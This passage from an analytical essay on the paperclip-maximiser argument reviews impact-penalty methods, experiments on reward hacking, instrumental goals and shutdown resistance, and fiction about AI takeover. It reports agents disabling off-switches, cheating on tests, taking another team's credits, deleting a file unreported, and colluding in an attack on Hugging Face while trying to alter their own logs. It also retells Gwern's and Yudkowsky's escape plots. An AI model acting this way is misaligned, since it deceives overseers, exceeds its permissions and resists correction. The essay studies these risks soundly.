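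Relative reachability penalises larger losses more than smaller ones, but not always by much. A collection of 100 vases, each either intact or broken, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking all 100 makes all but one unreachable, so the penalty for destroying the whole collection is less than twice the penalty for breaking a single vase.

The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish away, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done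 nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and follow both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its main one. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward that the agent could expect under auxiliary function *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

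Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*), where R is the main reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and Scale(*s*) is the sum of the Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅). The agent loses reward for any large change in its ability to pursue other goals.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are displaying vases, keeping the floor clean and making widgets. If the agent does nothing, their values are 10, 8 and 2. If it breaks a vase, they are 0, 6 and 2. The penalty is the total change, 12. Dividing this by the scale, 20, and multiplying by λ = 0.67 takes about 0.4 from the agent's reward. If the shortcut through the vase earns 1 before the penalty, it earns about 0.6 after it, so the agent goes round if that earns 0.9 with no penalty.

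The penalty also counts increases in ability, which is meant to discourage resistance. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that is about to shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Turner and colleagues tested this and four other situations in small grid worlds, with randomly chosen auxiliary rewards. Their agent passed all five tests when it planned several steps ahead. An agent using the original form of relative reachability disabled its off-switch and put a rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected this agent to pass too if it used their baseline and counted increases.

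A version of their own agent that compared only single steps also disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for acting now is only 1. Planning ahead fixes this because the agent then compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until it is shut down.

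Both measures concern what the agent could do, which may differ from what people could do. A machine that covered a city with factories might be able to take them down again. Relative reachability would then count much of the change as reversible, even if the machine would never reverse it. The measure would still count the deaths as irreversible, because no action could bring those people back.

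Turner returned to the method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Overman and Bayati adapted the method's penalty for supervising AI agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They identify three weaknesses in the original: it requires the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models, and they raise λ after a harmful action and lower it after a safe one. In their tests, weak overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was deliberately working against them.

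The guarantee applies to the long-run rate of harm. With a target of 1%, about ten in every thousand of the agent's actions may still be harmful, and the controller becomes stricter only after harm has occurred. This helps when people can repair each mistake, but it does not prevent a first mistake that kills everyone.

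## Tests on current AI systems

Nobody can test the whole chain from a proxy objective to a ruined world, because a system able to complete it might leave nobody to record the result. Researchers can test parts of it on systems too weak to do that much harm. Most of their evidence concerns the first two links: the gap between a proxy and what people want, and the pressure on a system to take resources and resist correction. A little bears on uniformity, but none of it includes a uniform or irreversible outcome of the kind the argument predicts.

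### Pushing a reward model too far

Measuring how far a reward model departs from people's real opinions would require people to rate an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 series against these proxies.

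They did this in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, while best-of-*n* sampling leaves it alone, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, although the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score fits the formula

R = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when the system chooses from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it is down to about 1.16, and the system would need about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

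Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a more capable system to exploit a given proxy more severely, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by present standards.

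In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. With M comparisons, the improvement in the gold score grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Developers who optimise further than their data supports risk making the answers worse.

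Both studies support the first link, but they measure the gap between two models. If the gold model makes some of the same errors as the proxies, the gap between a proxy and real people's judgements could be larger. The worst result in either study is also only a poor answer, and developers can go back to an earlier version.

### Keeping quantities in balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can recognise when they have enough of something. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, four simple tasks:

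- harvesting a renewable resource without running it down;
- keeping one quantity near a target while random events push it up and down;
- keeping two such quantities near their targets;
- dividing ten units at each step between two stocks, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance.

Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step it received the full history, with a separate reward for each objective, and output one or two numbers.

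Both models handled the single quantity well. With the renewable resource, GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much. The most striking failures occurred with two quantities, often after many sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept quantity A close to its target of 100 but added more and more to quantity B, from 20 units at step 32 to 325 at step 99. B finished nearly 11,000 above its target. By then, each large addition gained the model a few hundred points, while the penalty for the excess was over 100,000 points per step.

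In the fourth task, as in the example of the 100 plots of land, diminishing returns make a mixture best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units fairly evenly, but from step 11 onwards it put all ten into stock A. It ended with 1,076 of A and 154 of B. At that point, ten more units of A would have added about 0.9 points and ten more of B about 6.3, even before counting the penalty for imbalance. Explicitly telling the models to balance the stocks helped, but some runs still failed.

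This bears on the third link because the system produced something close to uniformity when its best result was a mixture. But the mixture scored far more, and a competent maximiser would have chosen it, so the near-uniformity did not come from pursuing the stated objective too well. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one explanation, that a language model tends to continue the pattern of its own recent answers, so after a long run of "10, 0" it gives the same answer again. This habit could do real damage if the numbers controlled the water level in a reservoir, but it would give the system no reason to stop an engineer from taking over.

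Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading the logs. They present selected runs without giving an overall failure rate, and they report that some runs went well throughout. The study shows that the failure happens in these two models, but not how common it is or whether it still happens in the much stronger models of 2026.

### Signs of instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and other deception. In one scenario, the model manages a team of three. A team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace the model if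 he thinks the project will fail. Another language model judges whether the response shows instrumental behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers released copies from many stages. They trained it first to imitate good answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming.

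| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate for a larger model of the same family fell from 35.5% before these last two stages to 22.4% after them. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour here, and the final models showed less of it than the models trained only to imitate answers. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. If so, the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the outside world, where resources would help.

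The figures are also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on about 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% at step 200. The main limitation is that the models only wrote text. A model may describe a plan it would never carry out, or learn not to mention a plan it would carry out.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks on isolated computers. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a budget shortfall threatens to slow a company's cloud services. The model can reduce its use of the services or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

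The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The versions of the tasks help to explain why it happened:

- When the official procedure could not succeed, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task, but in only 1 of 210 if it didn't.
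- Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

The second comparison is good evidence for the second link, because permission was the same in both cases and only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. It also means that about a fifth of the 86 cases broke no rule. Most of the models that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first. In one run where that procedure left the budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

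Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent plans against the users' interests. They note that their tests are short and have no irreversible consequences outside the isolated computers. An agent that moves 500 credits to finish a job has a use for that amount, but its behaviour doesn't indicate that it would try to acquire a million.

Evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were solving a series of mathematics problems and were told partway through to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note, a later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that such experiments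 need substantially more supporting evidence to justify a catastrophic conclusion. A model that protects its current task from interruption fits the second link, but people can still switch all of these models off.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A paperclip maximiser makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of real models are like that, or whether the models fail in a different way at each attempt. They measured this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its average error into two parts:

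error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. "Incoherence" is variance divided by average squared error. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 and 14 equally often has the same error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 12 and 16 equally often has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/20, or 0.2.

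Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. For answers that aren't numbers, they used measures equivalent to bias (systematic error) and variance (inconsistent error). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate an optimiser searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

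Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would weaken the second and third links, since a system that pursues a different goal at each attempt won't spend years converting the Earth. It would only partly weaken the fourth, because an incoherent system wouldn't resist people correcting its mistakes but could still destroy something irreplaceable. Hägele and colleagues also observe that averaging many answers reduces variance, but that this is often impossible for actions in the real world because they can't be undone.

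One reply to this conclusion is that incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it can rise while the error itself shrinks. If squared bias falls from 60 to 1 and variance from 40 to 4, incoherence doubles from 40% to 80%, even though the model now has far less of both kinds of error.

Hägele and colleagues give the reply most relevant to proxies. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so the training objective and the intended one were nearly the same. With a badly specified objective, they expect a more capable model to have less variance and come closer to what its developers rewarded, so nearly all the remaining error would come from the objective itself. The argument about proxies assumes this situation, which their experiments didn't test.

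Pihlakas and Kuriakose also argue that their models did not merely become incoherent, because the failures followed the same few patterns. This is reasonable for GPT-4o mini, which kept adding more to quantity B, although it may just have been repeating its earlier actions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of a consistent wrong aim comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

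OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

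The incident supports the first link, because the agents pursued a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted to measure their skill. It also supports the second, because they gained access to another company's computers as a means to that score. Hundreds of agents worked towards the same wrong aim for days and divided the work among themselves, so their behaviour is difficult to describe as a "hot mess". Hägele and colleagues studied single models, so their results may not carry over to large groups of agents that can check and build on each other's work.

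In other respects the agents were unlike the optimiser in the argument. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they had any use for resources beyond that. Some risked failing their own tasks, and a few crashed their own runs, to gather information for the group. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had reason to preserve itself instead. The attack lost momentum once many of the runs, including those of its main coordinators, had ended and the agents had found little of use.

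At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But people use the same records to find out what an agent has done, so altering them would still have made correction harder.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation* called the terms of access extremely restrictive. Another reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, so that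 people could honour it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

### How often agents cheat

The Hugging Face attack was a single event under unusual conditions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides a more general comparison of models. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good result by cheating. The headline figure for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

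*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The difference between Google's two models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating.

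If ordinary work resembled the tests, even an agent with the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The rate could be higher when a task can't be done honestly. The agents in the July incident often had impossible tasks, and blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect in the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. But the rate could be lower in ordinary work, because some tests may give models more temptation to cheat.

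In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent met its measurable target by destroying something the target left out, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot does. A team can normally rebuild such a file from its source code, so this loss is a nuisance and an example of the first link. Deleting the only copy of a scientific archive in the same way would be irreversible, though on a very small scale.

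The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its own tests of what models can do. All five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute points out that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A test score is itself a proxy, and it can mislead people who use it to judge how dangerous a system is.

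It is uncertain whether minor cheating predicts anything worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it predicts worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions a study that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The study gives this view some support, as does the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. But an agent that cheats to finish a job may have no aims beyond the job, and the argument about a powerful optimiser depends on a system having aims that reach much further.

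### Anthropic's own estimate of the risk

Anthropic assessed the danger from its own models in a risk report published in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low, up from very low in its previous report of 24 February, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

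This is a company's judgement of its own products. The risk could be low because the models are well aligned, or because they are badly aligned but too weak to take over. Weakness would protect people only until the models became more capable. The report describes the situation on 15 July 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.

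## The scenario in fiction and games

No experiment can run the whole scenario, but writers and game designers can describe it from beginning to end. Their stories descend from much older ones in which somebody gets exactly what they asked for. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* lists King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, literal genies and some Jewish tales of golems as examples.

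### Wishes granted literally

The god Dionysus owes King Midas a favour, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He is delighted until he tries to eat. Slap Happy Larry's *King Midas an Ancient AI Allegory* credits Aristotle with a version in which Midas starves. In Ovid's version, Midas begs Dionysus for help and washes the power off in a river. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and then can't remember the word that stops it. He chops it in two, but both halves carry water, and the house floods until the sorcerer comes home and ends the spell.

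Ovid's Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice escape because someone more powerful than the magic is willing to undo it. Most stories about runaway machines have no such rescuer.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, brought the sorcerer's apprentice into writing on automation in 1960. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* quotes passages in which he also imagines a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points at the cost of every interest" its people have, even national survival. Suppose the rules give a point for each enemy city destroyed and deduct one for each of the country's own cities lost. A war that destroys 60 enemy cities and 50 of the country's own would score ten points, which is more than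 the zero points for peace.

Wiener also gave a reason why the sorcerer might come home too late. A machine may act so fast and irrevocably that people can't step in before it finishes, so they would have to be sure in advance that they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

Writers on AI still use the Midas myth. On 5 December 2026, Live Science published an extract from *God AI*, a book by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh and Osborne (2026) use the king's name for cases where somebody gives an advanced AI a badly thought-out prompt, with potentially disastrous results. A prompt is more like a wish than a trained-in goal is, because a person chooses the words. But a user can normally withdraw a prompt, so the comparison holds only if the system carries on after the user withdraws it.

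In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, Russell uses the same story to argue that a robot should treat what people ask for as evidence of what they want, and should learn the rest by watching them. Such a robot would have told Midas that he probably wanted to turn only a few objects to gold, by pointing at each one and saying a magic word. This would have given him a way to turn the power off, which he had forgotten to ask for.

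### Objectives that are nearly right

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), Underhill sells household robots in a small town. A new firm arrives with much better robots called humanoids, which follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for nothing, and soon they have replaced the police and bank clerks and put Underhill out of business. Then they start to forbid anything that might cause an injury.

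People would like machines to do all three things in the directive, but when obeying and guarding conflict, the humanoids always put guarding first. They refuse orders to go away because people would be less safe without them. Like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, they sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, which here includes people's freedom and useful work. When people become unhappy, the humanoids treat the unhappiness as another harm and cure it with brain surgery.

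The humanoids change what people do all day but leave most of the planet's matter alone. The result is much closer to Bostrom's false utopia than to his paperclip factories. Nobody has to die, but everyone ends up in the same condition, with nothing left to do.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that ruined his home planet, so he built machines that no human could misuse. The same protection prevents anyone from correcting them. Sledge and Underhill aim a beam at the humanoids' distant control centre, but it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up contented and has forgotten that he invented them. The outcome is permanent because the humanoids actively resist correction, and their surgery also removes people's wish to oppose them.

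Williamson tells the story from inside one household, where each new service looks like a kindness, which makes it easy to see why people accept the machines. This viewpoint also hides how the machines could keep interpreting one short rule the same way on thousands of planets for decades, which is the problem of drift that Forethought takes seriously.

"Friendship is Optimal" (2012) is a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), a page of Iceman's forum posts, describes it as the story of an optimiser written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". A programmer called Hanna builds the AI, Celest-A.I., to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Celest-A.I. works out that it can satisfy people better by uploading them, which means copying their minds into the game and destroying their bodies, but Hanna's rules allow this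 only with consent.

The AI keeps to the wording of that rule. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, consent need not be informed, so the AI can get a reluctant man drunk before asking him. It can also ask as often as it likes, and TV Tropes notes that a "yes" shouted in anger still counts. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in each day has about a 2.6% chance of holding out for ten years.

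One man holds out until he dies, the last human on Earth, but his refusal doesn't save the planet. The AI is required to satisfy only what fits its definition of a human, and it treats everything else as material for building computers. It takes apart the Earth, then the solar system, then other galaxies. It uploads one alien species that fits the definition and destroys others that don't.

Nearly all matter therefore ends up as hardware, which makes the end state physically uniform. But the hardware runs a different private world for each person, designed around their values and filled with companions made for them. Life inside these worlds could well be more varied than it was on Earth.

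Readers disagree about this ending. The essayist Gwern, in *MLP*, reports that they split evenly between utopia and horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reader thought it would be hell but still better than the world today. A commenter on *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* would choose it over the present world but does not claim it is the best possible one. On a forum page headed *Friendship is Optimal*, a writer calls the characters absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who tinkers with building minds. TV Tropes says that some readers needed to be told that the story was meant to be cosmic horror.

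Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the ending with. Two readers could both rate the present world at 10, the ending at 50 and the best possible future at 1,000. The one who compares the ending with the present would call it a fivefold improvement, while the one who compares it with the best possible future would call it a loss of 95% of what people could have had. The destruction of the aliens is harder to dismiss. The AI's definition left them out, and so does a reader who judges the ending only by what happens to human beings.

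Iceman makes the ending look better by including worse alternatives. Celest-A.I. stops a rival AI just before it releases a plague that would have fixed every human face in a kind of smile, much like Yudkowsky's smile machine. The story also keeps the aliens mostly offstage, while the reader spends a long time with satisfied ponies.

The outcome is permanent because the original bodies and the Earth no longer exist, and the uploaded people depend on the AI for every moment of their lives. They may also not want a change. By the end, Hanna badly wants not to have made a terrible mistake, and the AI can satisfy that want whether or not she made one.

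### Objectives that leave people out

In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player plays as Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. The game has three phases and starts with little on the screen except a button for making a paperclip.

1. **Business.** The player starts with 1,000 inches of wire, sells paperclips and buys machines to make more. Human supervisors grant "trust", which allows the AI more processors and memory. Curing cancer earns trust, and so does giving the supervisors money. At 100 trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, advertising drones that bring the whole world under the AI's control.
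2. **The Earth.** Money and customers vanish from the screen. In their place is a figure for available matter, 6 × 10²⁷ grams, which is about the mass of the Earth. Drones gather it and turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into paperclips.
3. **Space.** Self-copying probes look for the rest of the universe's matter, which the game puts at 3 × 10⁵⁵ grams. When the Earth is gone, the player has finished about one part in 5 × 10²⁷ of the job. Some probes drift away from the goal as they copy themselves, and the player has to fight them.

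When almost everything is paperclips, the leader of the drifted probes offers the player a fresh start in another universe. A player who refuses can take apart the remaining probes and factories, and finally the AI's own processors and memory, to make the last few paperclips. Instrumental convergence implies this ending, because the AI needed its computers only as a means, and with no matter left to convert, they are worth more as paperclips. A real maximiser that believed the offer might prefer the other universe, because there would be more matter there.

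Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how *Universal Paperclips* affects its players, who first have to train themselves to care more about paperclips than money. A friend of the reviewer sent late-night messages while playing, including "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt". A player can finish the game without a hostile thought, which answers Pinker's complaint that these scenarios project alpha-male psychology onto machines better than most arguments do. But the player supplies the goal, so the game is not evidence that software would acquire it. The game also doesn't show the victims. The Earth's population disappears when the player presses a button, and is presumably included in the figure for available matter.

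Rhizome objects that an AI clever enough to take over would see people as a resource, and could use them just by giving them something to click. The game's first phase fits this, since the machine depends on customers and supervisors. It stops needing them once drones can contribute more to production than people can.

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) starts with an ordinary machine-learning experiment. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook launches a training run and goes out to the bars of San Francisco, leaving it unattended. The system, HQU, learns to get high rewards on a huge range of tasks. It then finds an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy that makes paperclips, and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own.

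HQU puts the probability that it is Clippy at about 0.001%. It works out that Clippy would seize the computer that holds its reward and set the reward as high as possible. If an ordinary task is worth 1 and control of the reward is worth a billion, even a 0.001% chance of control is worth 10,000. HQU begins to favour actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and counts those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy.

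The plot hardly depends on the role-play, because control of the reward would be just as valuable to HQU whatever character it played. The important assumption is that HQU cares about the reward itself. Turner came to doubt that trained systems generally do. Gwern says explicitly that HQU knows people would call taking control of the reward cheating, and that it doesn't mind.

The takeover lasts about a week. HQU, now calling itself Clippy, copies itself to a badly protected website and steals money through a flaw in a cryptocurrency. It spends the money on computing power at $50 million an hour, then uses a bug in the Linux operating system to take over a billion devices. It could have hidden for years, but it hurries because it can't be completely sure that nobody has noticed its escape. By the end, Clippy is almost certain that the universe is empty, but again not completely, and the world's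 remaining missiles launch, apparently to carry it into space. Similarly, Bostrom's machine recounts its 32 paperclips because it can't be completely sure how many it has made.

Gwern fills the story with real techniques and incidents, and supplies an annotated bibliography. This helps a reader who finds "the AI escapes" too vague, because each step has a mechanism that somebody could check. But a reference shows at most that a single step is possible. The plot needs at least six pieces of luck:

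- the run is too small for anyone to have to report it;
- the training includes live internet access;
- no alarm goes off as 50 terabytes leave the building;
- the cryptocurrency has a flaw;
- Linux has a worse one;
- the people who receive a warning hesitate.

If each of the six steps had an independent 80% chance of happening, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance. A series of realistic steps can therefore be unlikely as a whole. This figure doesn't estimate the chance of a takeover, because the AI could have taken other routes.

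The story describes in technical detail how Clippy wins, but says very little about what it then does with the planet. Tiny machines dissolve people into "gray goo", and the last headings, for a year, a decade and a century later, have nothing under them. One passage mocks the objection that such a system wouldn't really think or want anything, by calling all the machine's thoughts and actions fake but the deaths real.

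Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title Williams (2026), in *Book review*, calls hyperbolic. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 processors overnight to see whether it can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Training has left Sable with odd preferences that nobody chose. During the night it realises it could satisfy them better if Galvanic didn't control it, and it keeps this to itself. After its release it copies itself elsewhere, gathers money and helpers, and has a virus made that causes many kinds of cancer.

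AI can design treatments for these cancers, so the survivors hand over more and more computers and factories to keep people alive. Their dependence protects Sable before it is strong enough to win a fight. Later it becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs anyone. Its industry covers the Earth and boils the oceans, people die out, and probes leave for other stars.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they don't expect events to follow the plot of the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator can predict the winner but not the moves. The story gives an example to people who can't imagine how software could kill anyone, and a reader who finds the virus far-fetched can still accept the argument around it. Because the plot isn't a prediction, it adds to that argument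 only by showing that somebody could think of a way it could happen. The story also assumes that training would produce Sable's preferences and that Sable would hide them, both of which the rest of the book has to establish.

### Could anyone have stopped it late?

| Work | Objective | Last attempt to stop the system | If the machines stopped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Keep people safe and content | A beam aimed at the control centre fails | Most people could take up their old lives |
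| "Friendship is Optimal" | Satisfy human values, with ponies | Individuals refuse to upload | Every uploaded person would be lost |
| *Universal Paperclips* | Make paperclips | None after the HypnoDrones | Only paperclips would be left |
| "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | Raise a reward score | Governments and companies shut down much of the internet | Probably nobody would be left to rebuild |
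| The story of Sable | Odd preferences left by training | None that comes close | Nobody would be left to rebuild |

People survive in the two works where the objective is nearly right. The humanoids and Celest-A.I. can't succeed without people, because their objectives are about them. In the other three works, people are useful at first but later become obstacles. The difference depends on what the objective covers, and making the machine kinder would not be enough to change it. Celest-A.I., for example, treats aliens outside its definition of people the same way the paperclip machine treats everyone.

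Only Lantz's objective is foolish in the way Midas's wish is. In the two most recent stories, MoogleBook wanted a system that was good at many tasks and Galvanic wanted mathematics, and neither asked for anything like what it got. These stories match the inner reading of the paperclip example, and Russell's advice to Midas would have done little to help either company.

All five systems are easy to stop early. Hanna had already built one dangerous AI, for an earlier game, and shut it down. In Lantz's game, the supervisors could refuse to grant more trust, although the rules never let them take any back. Gwern's researcher could have checked his logs.

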